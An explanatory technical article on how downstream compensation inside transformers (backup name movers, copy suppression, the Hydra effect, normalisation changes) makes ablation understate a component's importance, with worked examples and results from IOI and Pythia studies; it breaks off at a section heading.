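# Correcting ablation-based importance estimates for downstream compensation

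## How is a component's importance measured by ablation?

Ablation estimates how much one part of a neural network matters. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces the part's output with zeros, an average or some other substitute, and records how much the final output changes. The method is standard in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

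Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that circuit discovery (the search for the subset of a model that carries out a task), attribution and the evaluation of unlearning all infer a part's contribution from ablations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, propose checking other importance scores against the measured effect of an intervention, which they treat as the ground truth. An ablation's measured effect can mislead if later parts of the model make up for the loss, which is known as self-repair. Researchers have proposed several corrections for this, all based on the same account of how a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, turns text into a prediction.

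### The residual stream and the logits

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each head and each MLP adds its output to the vector it reads and passes on the sum.

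Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They also show that the heads in a layer, which the original transformer paper describes as one concatenated block, are mathematically equivalent to separate heads that each add a term of their own. This is why it makes sense to remove a single head. At a given position, the residual stream after the last layer is

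$$r = e + \sum_i c_i$$

where $e$ is the embedding and $c_i$ is the output of component $i$. A component is anything that adds a term to the sum. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, count attention layers, single heads, MLP layers and single neurons, and the embedding too for simplicity. The grain is up to the researcher, since an attention layer's output is just the sum of its heads' outputs.

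Two steps lead from $r$ to a prediction. First the model normalises the stream, dividing it by a number $\sigma$ proportional to its size. In RMSNorm, the variant in the model that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied, this number is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} r_j^2}$$

with $d$ the length of the vector. LayerNorm, the older variant, also subtracts the vector's mean and adds a learned offset, but those steps are linear and fold into the neighbouring weights. Only the division is left over as a nonlinear step. The model then takes the dot product of the normalised stream with one fixed vector $w_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, the score that the model later converts into a probability:

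$$\ell_t = \frac{w_t \cdot r}{\sigma} = \frac{w_t \cdot e}{\sigma} + \sum_i \frac{w_t \cdot c_i}{\sigma}$$

So a logit is a sum with one term per component, plus a constant from LayerNorm's offset. The term $w_t \cdot c_i / \sigma$ is component $i$'s direct contribution to the logit of token $t$. This split is exact for the run that produced it but less reliable for other runs, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream and will usually shift when a component changes.

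Each component reads the stream as it stands when the component runs, so $c_{20}$ may depend on $c_3$, although the sum doesn't show this. Removing $c_3$ in an ablation therefore takes one term out of the sum and may change many others.

### A test case: indirect object identification

Most of the early work on these questions used one small task in one small model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. They named the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Researchers still use the task. For example, *Reading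 Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) audits the same model on it.

The usual output measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit can change without any change in the model's predictions. Taking the difference cancels any such constant. The odds of "Mary" against "John" are $e$ raised to the logit difference. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model scored the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time. For prompts without an obvious rival answer, researchers use the logit of one token minus the average logit over the vocabulary. McGrath and colleagues choose the model's top prediction as that token, and Rushing and Nanda choose the token that actually comes next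 in the text.

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues propose for the task is short: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output what remains. They attribute it to 26 attention heads in seven groups. (A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.)

- Previous-token heads copy information about a name onto the token that follows it.
- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend mainly to the first, and signal that the name has already occurred.
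- Induction heads produce the same signal by another route, attending from the second "John" to the token after the first one, where the previous-token heads have written.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry that signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers' attention away from "John".
- Name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
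- Negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) attend in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to.
- Backup name movers do not normally move the name to the output, but do so when the name movers are ablated.

### What goes in place of the ablated output

Deleting a component requires choosing what the rest of the model receives in place of its output. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists three replacements as the most common. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over some dataset, and resample ablation with the component's output on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and activation patching among the many other names for resample ablation.

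Zero, mean and resample ablation remove different parts of a head's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits that output into an average part and a part that varies with the input, $c(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. It follows that resample ablation keeps $\mu$ and replaces $\delta(x)$ with $\delta(x')$, the varying part from another prompt. If later components rely on $\mu$ being constant, zero ablation disrupts them in a way that is unrelated to the current prompt. Wang and colleagues suspected this when zero ablation gave them noisy results, and they switched to mean ablation.

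When a component's output is replaced with an average, the choice of prompts to average over matters. Some useful facts are the same in every IOI prompt, such as the fact that one of the names occurs twice, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve them. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with no single plausible answer, built from the same templates but with three unrelated names. They also averaged within each template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role and the replacement removed the answer without disrupting the grammar.

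Resampling replaces a component's output with one it really produces on another prompt, but this adds noise because the replacement also reflects that prompt's content. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation. On average, these brought the ablated layer's direct contribution to roughly zero, though single replacements varied substantially.

So the effect of ablating head 9.6 is not well defined until we specify the replacement value, the output metric and the reference distribution. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the result depends on these choices and that papers often leave them implicit.

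### Total, direct and indirect effect

The experimenter must also decide what the rest of the model is allowed to do once the component's output has changed. McGrath and colleagues treat the network as a causal graph, with activations as the variables and the model's computations as the arrows, and borrow three definitions from causal inference.

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. The researcher replaces the component's output and lets everything after it respond. Later heads may attend to different positions, later MLPs may activate differently, and the normalisation scale may change.

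To measure the direct effect, the researcher replaces the component's output but keeps the outputs of all later components at their values from the unablated run, so the change can reach the logits only along the residual stream.

For the indirect effect, the component instead keeps its clean output in the final sum, while everything after it takes the values it would have had under the ablation.

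In symbols, let $c$ be the component's clean output and $\tilde{c}$ the replacement. Write $m(c)$ for the state of all later computation when it receives $c$, and $Y$ for the output measure, such as the logit difference. Then

$$\text{TE} = Y(\tilde{c},\, m(\tilde{c})) - Y(c,\, m(c))$$

$$\text{DE} = Y(\tilde{c},\, m(c)) - Y(c,\, m(c))$$

$$\text{IE} = Y(c,\, m(\tilde{c})) - Y(c,\, m(c))$$

Each score is the ablated value minus the clean value, the convention that McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda also use for changes in the logits. A negative score means the component was helping. But Barez and colleagues subtract in the other order, so a helpful component scores positive.

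The direct effect needs no second run of the model. With all later outputs and the scale $\sigma$ fixed, only one term of the sum changes, and for the IOI logit difference

$$\text{DE} = \frac{(w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}) \cdot (\tilde{c} - c)}{\sigma}$$

Under zero ablation, $\tilde{c}$ is zero, so the direct effect is exactly minus the component's direct contribution. Under resample ablation, this holds approximately, provided that the replacement writes little in the direction of the answer. Rushing and Nanda use "direct effect" differently, to mean the contribution itself, which is positive for a helpful head, and they write the change in that contribution as a separate quantity.

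In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe measuring a head's direct and indirect effects by adding and subtracting its outputs at the end of the residual stream. For the direct effect, they run the model without ablation, then subtract the head's output from the final residual stream and add the ablated output. For the indirect effect, they ablate the head in place, so that later components respond to the change, then subtract the ablated output from the final residual stream and add the original back.

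Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit difference, and a later MLP adds another 0.3 in response to the head's output. Zero-ablating the head gives a direct effect of −0.5, an indirect effect of −0.3 and a total effect of −0.8. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect because the residual stream is a sum, and the equality is exact if the ablation doesn't change the normalisation scale. If the scale changes from $\sigma$ to $\tilde{\sigma}$, the definitions above give $\text{TE} = \text{IE} + (\sigma/\tilde{\sigma})\,\text{DE}$ instead.

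The IOI heads differ in how directly they affect the answer. Only a component that writes at the final position can have a direct effect on the prediction made there, because information moves between positions only through attention heads. The duplicate-token heads write at the second "John", so any effect they have on the answer is indirect. The S-inhibition heads write at the final position, but their role in the circuit is to change where the name movers attend, which is also an indirect effect. The name movers have a direct effect because they write the answer itself.

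Wang and colleagues found the name movers by using path patching to look for direct effects on the logits. Path patching replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the model. They chose routes through the residual stream and the MLPs but not through other attention heads, so their "direct" effect includes changes in the MLPs' outputs and is somewhat looser than the definition above. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it.

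### What ablation should show

A researcher can measure a component's importance by its direct contribution, which can be read off a clean run, or by its total effect, which requires an ablation. The two measures should generally differ, because much of a component's effect may pass through other components. It seems that the total effect should therefore be the larger of the two whenever they differ.

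McGrath and colleagues spell out the reasoning. Ablating a component destroys what it wrote towards the answer, and that loss is the direct effect. The ablation may also break later components that relied on the same output. A later component that never used it will carry on as before, and one that did use it now works from damaged input and should, if anything, do worse. On this view the indirect effect is zero or negative for any component that helps, and so

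$$\text{TE} \le \text{DE} < 0$$

Ablating a component would then do at least as much damage as the loss of its direct contribution. For a late name mover, with few components after it, the damage should be close to that minimum, while for a head that many later components read from, it should be much larger. This assumption makes an ablation score look like a safe measure of importance, because ablating a head that directly adds 0.5 to the "Mary" logit should lower that logit by at least 0.5.

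## How does downstream compensation make an ablation understate a component?

Ablating a head often lowers a logit by much less than the head was directly adding to it, because some later components change their outputs in ways that push the logit back up. A made-up example with three components illustrates this.

### A worked example

Head A adds 1.0 to the logit of the right answer. In a later layer, component N reads A's output and subtracts 0.4. Without A's output, N would subtract nothing. Head B, also in a later layer, adds 0.3 when A's output is missing and nothing otherwise. Nothing else affects the logit, and the normalisation scale stays the same.

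| | A | N | B | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | +1.0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A zero-ablated | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |

The logit falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so A's total effect is −0.3, although its direct effect is −1.0. The difference is an indirect effect of +0.7, though under the earlier argument it could only be zero or negative. A researcher who scored A by ablation alone would credit it with less than a third of its direct contribution to the logit.

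The 0.7 is self-repair, and it has two sources. N was cancelling part of A's output, which Rushing and Nanda call erasure. Ablating A ended the cancellation and gave back 0.4, an effect they call anti-erasure. The other 0.3 is replacement, in which B makes a contribution that was absent from the clean run.

An ablation score adds N's and B's responses together, but only B's response makes the score understate what A contributed to the clean output. If N were the only later component, the clean logit would be 0.6 and the ablated logit 0. The total effect of −0.6 would equal in size what A added to the clean output after N's response, since the full 1.0 never reached the output. If B were the only later component, the clean logit would be 1.0, all of it from A, but ablating A would lower it by only 0.7, so the ablation would miss 0.3 of what A supplied.

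Rushing and Nanda count N's negative contribution as erasure only if N subtracts because of what A wrote. If some earlier component drove both A and N, N would still subtract 0.4 after A's ablation, so it would not be compensating for the loss of A. A clean run can therefore show which components oppose A, but finding out which of them depend on A requires an intervention.

### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

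Wang and colleagues discovered that other heads can replace ablated ones while checking whether they had missed any name movers. Most types of head in their circuit came in several copies, so they ablated all three name movers at once. They expected the task to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. They then repeated their path patching on the ablated model and identified the backup name movers, the eight heads that now had the largest direct influence on the answer.

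The eight backup heads differ in what they do in the undamaged model. Four closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends mainly to the first "John" and copies that, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. So "backup" describes what these heads do on this task after this particular ablation. Rushing and Nanda point out that on more general text, some of them move names without any ablation.

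Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same ablation again and recorded where the lost contribution went. They used zero ablation and one sentence template, whereas Wang and colleagues had used mean ablation and 15 templates. The different prompts probably explain why their clean logit difference is 2.57 rather than 3.56.

| Direct contribution to the logit difference | Clean run | Name movers ablated |
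|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| **Whole model's logit difference** | **2.57** | **2.29** |

(The heads don't add up exactly to the last row because MLPs and the embedding also contribute. Each column uses its own run's normalisation scale, so the changes include any rescaling.)

The name movers were contributing 2.52, but removing them lowered the total by only 0.28, about a ninth of that. The backup heads tripled their contribution, a rise of 1.11. But the contribution of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the documented backups account for only about half of the compensation.

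The other 133 heads include the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of "Mary" in the clean run. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains that when earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, these heads attend back to that word and lower its logit. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" reaching these heads is weaker, so they attend to "Mary" less and lower its logit less. This reduced suppression is lifted erasure, and it occurs in the same circuit where Wang and colleagues had found replacement.

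To measure how much of the compensation came from the two negative heads, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's direct contribution before and after they ablated the name movers. The negative heads accounted for 39% of the net increase across all later heads. Most of the rest came from heads that had made little or no negative contribution before the ablation and then began to favour the right name.

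McDougall and colleagues used the heads' weights to work out how a name mover's output changes what later heads attend to. When a name mover copies "Mary", negative heads attend more to "Mary" and backup heads attend less. Ablating the name mover reverses both changes. Both reversals raise the logit of "Mary", because negative heads lower the logit of the name they attend to and backup heads raise it.

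It is less clear what the backup heads detect. Most of them must respond to something in the name movers' output besides the part that directly raises the final score for "Mary". McDougall and colleagues took that part out of the change that an ablation causes in the name movers' output, fed the rest to later heads, and found that most backup heads behaved much the same. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a name mover may also write a signal that the job is done. In support, they report that backup heads start moving names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers read. They treat the broader hypothesis as speculative, partly because other kinds of head, such as induction heads, don't seem to be repaired in this way.

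Head B in the worked example is also simpler than a real backup head. It contributes nothing until it switches on, whereas the eight real backups already contribute a total of 0.57 in the clean run and respond gradually. When Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers' outputs down in quarter steps, the size of the backups' outputs rose by 4%, 8%, 11% and finally 15%. The direct contribution of head 10.6, one of the eight, rises from +0.07 to +0.21 when the name movers are removed.

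A gradual response allows another explanation for apparent replacement. Ahmad and colleagues argue that a backup that seems to switch on may have been counteracting the earlier component's signal all along. They report that seven of the ten IOI heads their intervention could reach fit this pattern. B's numbers would fit it too if B always added 0.3 and subtracted 0.3 for every 1.0 that A wrote.

### Why the name movers and their backups both look unimportant

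Most ablation studies remove one component at a time, which can understate both a component and the one that compensates for it. In the worked example, ablating A lowers the logit by only 0.3 because B makes up for part of the loss. Ablating B alone doesn't change the logit, because B contributes nothing while A is intact. Ablating both lowers the logit from 0.6 to 0, which is twice the sum of the two separate losses.

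The IOI heads show the same pattern. When Gong and colleagues ablated heads singly, the losses added up to 0.30 for the three name movers and 0.37 for the eight backups. Ablating each group as a whole gave similar losses, 0.28 and 0.30. But ablating all eleven heads together produced a loss of 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 total from ablating them singly. For random sets of the same size, the joint loss was roughly the sum of the separate ones.

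This is a problem for anyone who uses ablation scores to decide which heads belong in a circuit. With a strict enough threshold, a search could discard both the name movers, which contribute most in the clean run, and the heads that take over from them. Checking direct contributions would identify the name movers, whose 2.52 is clear without any ablation. It would be less helpful for a head such as 10.6, whose clean contribution of 0.07 looks negligible. Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find such heads by scoring each head again after the name movers have been ablated.

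### The Hydra effect: compensation between whole layers

The IOI results come from one narrow task in a small model. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards a model for working without them. If dropout were the whole explanation, models trained without it shouldn't compensate.

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first larger test in July 2023. Their model had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, followed the design of DeepMind's Chinchilla, and was trained without dropout. They prompted it with 1,209 factual statements from the Counterfact dataset, each cut off before the final fact. One prompt was "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which continues with "baseball".

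Each attention layer and MLP layer received two scores on every prompt. The unembedding-based score is the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top prediction. The ablation-based score is the total effect that resample-ablating the whole layer at the last position has on that logit.

Contrary to expectation, the ablation-based score was the smaller of the two for most layers and prompts. The two scores were only weakly correlated, except in the late layers.

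To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and then measured the direct contribution of each of the other layers again. In their examples, ablating an attention layer such as layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Many MLP layers had been lowering the top prediction in the clean run, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

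#### Two functions with the same total effect

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate these two behaviours. Let $u$ be the input, let $x$ be a component that copies it, so that $x = u$ in the clean run, and let the output be

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

where $f$ is everything that happens downstream. They then ask which functions $f$ would make the total effect of setting $x$ to zero vanish, and give two:

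$$f(x,u) = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}$$

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}$$

With the first function, the output is zero before and after the ablation, because $f$ always cancels $x$. With the second, the output is $u$ both times, because $f$ supplies whatever $x$ stopped supplying. An ablation gives $x$ a score of zero in both cases, although $x$ adds nothing to the clean output in the first and provides all of it in the second. (McGrath and colleagues use "self-repair" here for replacement only.)

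The worked example combines partial versions of the two. With $u = 1$, N contributes $-0.4x$, and B contributes $0$ when $x = u$ and $0.3u$ otherwise.

#### The compensatory effect

Real layers only approximate these functions, so McGrath and colleagues measured how much the downstream layers change. Let $d$ be a layer's direct contribution in the clean run and $\tilde{d}$ its direct contribution after the ablation. The compensatory effect of ablating attention layer $k$, in a model with $L$ layers, is

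$$\text{CE}_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \left(\tilde{d}^{\,\text{attn}}_l - d^{\,\text{attn}}_l\right) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \left(\tilde{d}^{\,\text{MLP}}_l - d^{\,\text{MLP}}_l\right)$$

The second sum starts at $k$ because each layer's MLP runs after its attention. When the researcher ablates an MLP, both sums start at $k+1$. With the normalisation scale fixed, the compensatory effect equals the indirect effect, so $\text{TE} = \text{DE} + \text{CE}$. In the worked example, N changes from −0.4 to 0 and B from 0 to 0.3, so the compensatory effect is $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$.

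For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the compensatory effect against the clean direct contribution across all the prompts. The slope is the fraction of the lost contribution that later layers restore. A slope of one would mean that later layers restored all of it, leaving a total effect of zero. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so ablating these layers did damage, but much less than their direct contributions.

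The line fit the points best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance, so the layer's original contribution predicted the size of the repair quite accurately there. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. This matches the worked example, where later components restore 0.7 of A's 1.0.

Ablation mainly understates layers that contribute directly to the answer and still have a good part of the network after them. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect even though the layer contributed almost nothing directly, because so much later computation depended on it. The last layers have few components after them that could compensate.

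The source of the repair also changed with depth. When earlier layers were ablated, changes in later attention layers contributed more than changes in MLPs. By layer 22, the MLP response predicted the repair better, and at layer 23 nearly all of the repair came from MLPs lowering the top prediction less than they had before the ablation. Compensation was most predictable where it came mostly from this reduced suppression.

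#### What the 2023 result leaves open

The study rules out dropout as a necessary cause, though dropout may still have encouraged backups in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that if training itself sometimes breaks a component, a network that can cope without it would learn better.

The 70% figure is an early result from one model, one kind of prompt and one size of ablation. Factual prompts with a single clear answer may produce more or less repair than ordinary text. Replacing a whole attention layer is a much bigger disturbance than removing one head, so Rushing and Nanda later measured heads individually.

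Measuring whole layers also makes it hard to distinguish replacement from lifted erasure. McGrath and colleagues could see an attention layer's contribution grow, but not which of its heads were responsible. The growth could come from a backup head that starts to promote the answer or from a negative head that stops suppressing it, and the IOI circuit has both kinds in its last two layers. So whether compensation comes from attention or MLPs is only a rough guide to whether it is replacement or lifted erasure.

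### How much compensation depends on the model

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate the two sources head by head and compare models of different sizes. They study IOI prompts and ablate retrieval heads, which copy the right name to the output as the name movers do in GPT-2 small. Their accounting is exact:

$$\text{loss at the output} = \text{deficit} - \text{released suppression} - \text{backup response} - \text{normalisation}$$

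The deficit is the direct contribution of the ablated heads. Released suppression is the change in heads previously identified as copy suppressors, and the backup response is the net change in all other heads and MLPs. The last term accounts for the change in the normalisation scale. In the worked example, the equation is 0.3 = 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.

In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. The backup response supplied 0.51 of this and released suppression 0.32, and the small remainder came from normalisation. Released suppression is limited to 0.41 logits, because that is all the suppressing heads were subtracting in the clean run. The backup response has no such limit, and it was at least twice as large as released suppression once Gupta and colleagues ablated twenty or more heads. But the backup figure is a net total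 for everything outside the other groups, so part of it may come from components that erased less after the ablation but were not classified as suppressors.

Compensation also occurs when the heads are damaged but still running. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten retrieval heads to 4-bit precision. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

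Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. The same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models, so they matched the models at an equal deficit of 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, later computation restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the ablation had removed, and the model ended up marginally better at the task. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it restored only about 0.12, and the output lost the other 0.38.

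Both sources of repair were weaker in the larger model. Its copy suppressors subtracted only 0.2 logits in the clean run, compared with 1.1 in the smaller model, so there was much less to release. In a separate comparison at a deficit of about 0.8 logits, the remaining attention heads offset about 80% of what was left after the release in the smallest model and about 9% in the largest. Gupta and colleagues also found less repair in the larger models of a second family, OPT.

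On this task, an ablation would give retrieval heads in the smallest model a score near zero, with the wrong sign, because downstream compensation repairs more than the whole deficit. In the largest model, compensation repairs only about a quarter of the deficit, so the score would capture about three quarters of the heads' direct contribution. McGrath and colleagues found far more repair, 70%, in a model of 7 billion parameters, but they ablated whole layers and tested factual recall. Because repair varies this much, no fixed factor can convert an ablation score back into a direct contribution.

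## How is self-repair measured for a single attention head?

To find out how much of a head's lost contribution later computation restores, a researcher has to measure it for that head. Rushing and Nanda do this by comparing the change in the logit with the change in the head's direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta d$$

Here $d$ is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the token that actually comes next, and $\Delta$ again means the ablated value minus the clean value. Both values of $d$ use the normalisation scale from the clean run.

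If nothing downstream reacts to the ablation, the logit changes by $\Delta d$ and self-repair is zero. The metric is therefore the total effect minus the direct effect, TE − DE. When the normalisation scale doesn't change, the metric equals the indirect effect, just as the compensatory effect does for whole layers.

Rushing and Nanda use resample ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, so $\Delta d$ is usually close to $-d$. In their example, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is about $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

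They also measure each logit relative to the vocabulary's average, so a later layer that raised every logit equally wouldn't count as repairing anything.

### What the sign means

Self-repair can be positive or negative, and the meaning of the sign depends on whether the head was raising or lowering the logit. The second row below is Rushing and Nanda's example, and the other rows are made up.

| Clean direct contribution | Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
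|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No repair |
| +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | Partial repair |
| +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | Overcorrection |
| +0.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 | Downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial repair of a head that lowers the logit |

In the overcorrection row, the model gives the right token a higher logit without the head than with it. In the breakage row, the logit falls by more than the head contributed, because later components depended on the head's output and now do worse. Rushing and Nanda don't consider breakage self-repair and leave it out of their study.

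The last row describes a head that suppresses the token. Removing it should raise the logit by 0.5, but the logit rises by only 0.2 because later components take over part of the suppression. The two negative heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, behave like this. McDougall and colleagues explain that once 10.7 has suppressed a predicted word, less of the prediction is left for 11.10 to suppress. Ablating 10.7 therefore often makes 11.10 suppress more.

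A negative value could thus mean either breakage or repair, depending on the sign of $d$. For the same reason, averaging can hide repair. If a head raises the logit on one token and lowers it on another, repairs of +0.3 and −0.3 average to zero, even though later components compensated both times.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Earlier studies had used IOI sentences or factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs for single heads on ordinary text by running Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, its training dataset. They recorded each head's direct contribution at every token, ablated the heads one at a time, and averaged the results for each head.

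They then plotted each head as a point, with its average direct contribution on the horizontal axis and the average change in the logit on the vertical axis. A head with no repair falls on the line $y = -x$, since the logit loses exactly what the head contributed. A fully repaired head falls on the horizontal axis. Many heads fell between the two lines, including some in the last layer. Pythia runs the attention and MLP of each layer in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after the last-layer heads, and only the final normalisation can respond.

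A typical head makes a large direct contribution on only a few tokens, so an average of self-repair over all tokens mostly reflects text where the head contributes little directly. When comparing models, Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens (20,000 out of a million) where each head's direct contribution was highest. With this filter, they found self-repair in many later-layer heads across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, though they used fewer tokens for some of the larger models. The filtered averages describe each head at its most active, and they come from different text for different heads, so some of the difference between two heads' averages may come from the difference in text.

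Repair was incomplete on average, so ablating a head still changed the logit by a small but noticeable amount. The amount of repair also varied so much between heads that Rushing and Nanda rejected any simple rule such as "later components repair 70% of every late head".

The results for individual tokens were even less regular. Rushing and Nanda picked four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted 5,000 tokens for each. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed repair on average, but individual tokens ranged from almost no repair to overcorrection. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, the direct contribution had no clear relation to the change in the logit. This is surprising for 20.14, which makes substantial direct contributions. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may restore nearly all of its contribution.

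Rushing and Nanda expected ablating single heads to give cleaner results than ablating whole layers, but it didn't. Some of the scatter may be noise from resample ablation.

### Splitting the repair between heads, MLPs and normalisation

The total doesn't show which components did the repairing. Because the logit is a sum of direct contributions, Rushing and Nanda can split the repair into three parts:

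$$\text{self-repair} = \sum_{\text{later heads}} \Delta d_h + \sum_{\text{later MLPs}} \Delta d_m + \text{remainder}$$

They measure the first two sums and attribute whatever is left to the final normalisation. To see where the remainder comes from, write $\tilde{d}_i$ for component $i$'s contribution after the ablation, still using the clean scale $\sigma$. The ablated run actually divides by a different scale, $\tilde{\sigma}$, so its logit is $(\sigma/\tilde{\sigma})\sum_i \tilde{d}_i$, apart from a constant that cancels when the clean logit is subtracted. This gives

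$$\Delta\text{logit} = \sum_i (\tilde{d}_i - d_i) + \left(\frac{\sigma}{\tilde{\sigma}} - 1\right)\sum_i \tilde{d}_i$$

The first sum covers the ablated head and every later component, since earlier ones don't change. Subtracting the head's own $\Delta d$ leaves the contributions of the later heads and MLPs, plus the second term, the remainder.

Suppose the clean logit in the 0.5 example is 10.3. After the ablation, later heads add 0.15 and later MLPs add 0.05, so the contributions sum to $10.3 - 0.5 + 0.2 = 10.0$. If $\sigma/\tilde{\sigma}$ is 1.01, normalisation raises the logit to 10.1. The logit has then fallen by 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the 0.3 of repair consists of 0.15 from heads, 0.05 from MLPs and 0.10 from normalisation. A 1% change in the scale supplies a third of the repair because it multiplies the whole logit.

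Whether this last part should count as self-repair depends on how the direct effect is defined. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) instead measures a head's direct effect with the final normalisation allowed to respond. In GPT-2 small, the usual direct contribution differs from that measurement by about 49% of the effect's size, averaged over heads. Under the second definition, part of the remainder would count as direct effect rather than self-repair.

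Gupta and colleagues apply the same kind of accounting to sets of retrieval heads on IOI prompts. They report copy suppressors separately from other heads, but adding the two groups gives Rushing and Nanda's three parts. The table uses their comparison at a lost contribution of about 0.8 logits, with 2,000 new prompts.

| Pythia model | Lost contribution | Repair by heads | Repair by MLPs | Normalisation | Total repair |
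|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 1B | 0.80 | 1.06 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

In the three smaller models, the repair exceeds the loss, so they overcorrect on average, not just on a few tokens. Heads do nearly all of this repair. In the three larger models, total repair is smaller, and MLPs do a larger share of it.

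#### Which neurons do the repairing

Each of these parts is a net total, so a small value can result from large changes that mostly cancel. Rushing and Nanda measured individual neurons in the MLP part. They ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, chose the 2% of tokens where the last MLP layer repaired the most, and found the neuron that repaired the most on each token. That neuron usually lowered the logit in the clean run and lowered it less after the ablation, which is lifted erasure, even though the layer as a whole almost always raised the logit.

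A few neurons can account for much of the self-repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron, out of 11,008 in the layer, restored at least 10% of the head's direct contribution on more than 40% of the selected tokens. But these neurons change from prompt to prompt. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairing neurons on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest.

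Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the layer's neurons barely change, while the other 40% make mostly small changes that partly cancel out. The strongest repairers can therefore together account for more than 100% of the layer's net repair.

### What the 39% for copy suppression is a share of

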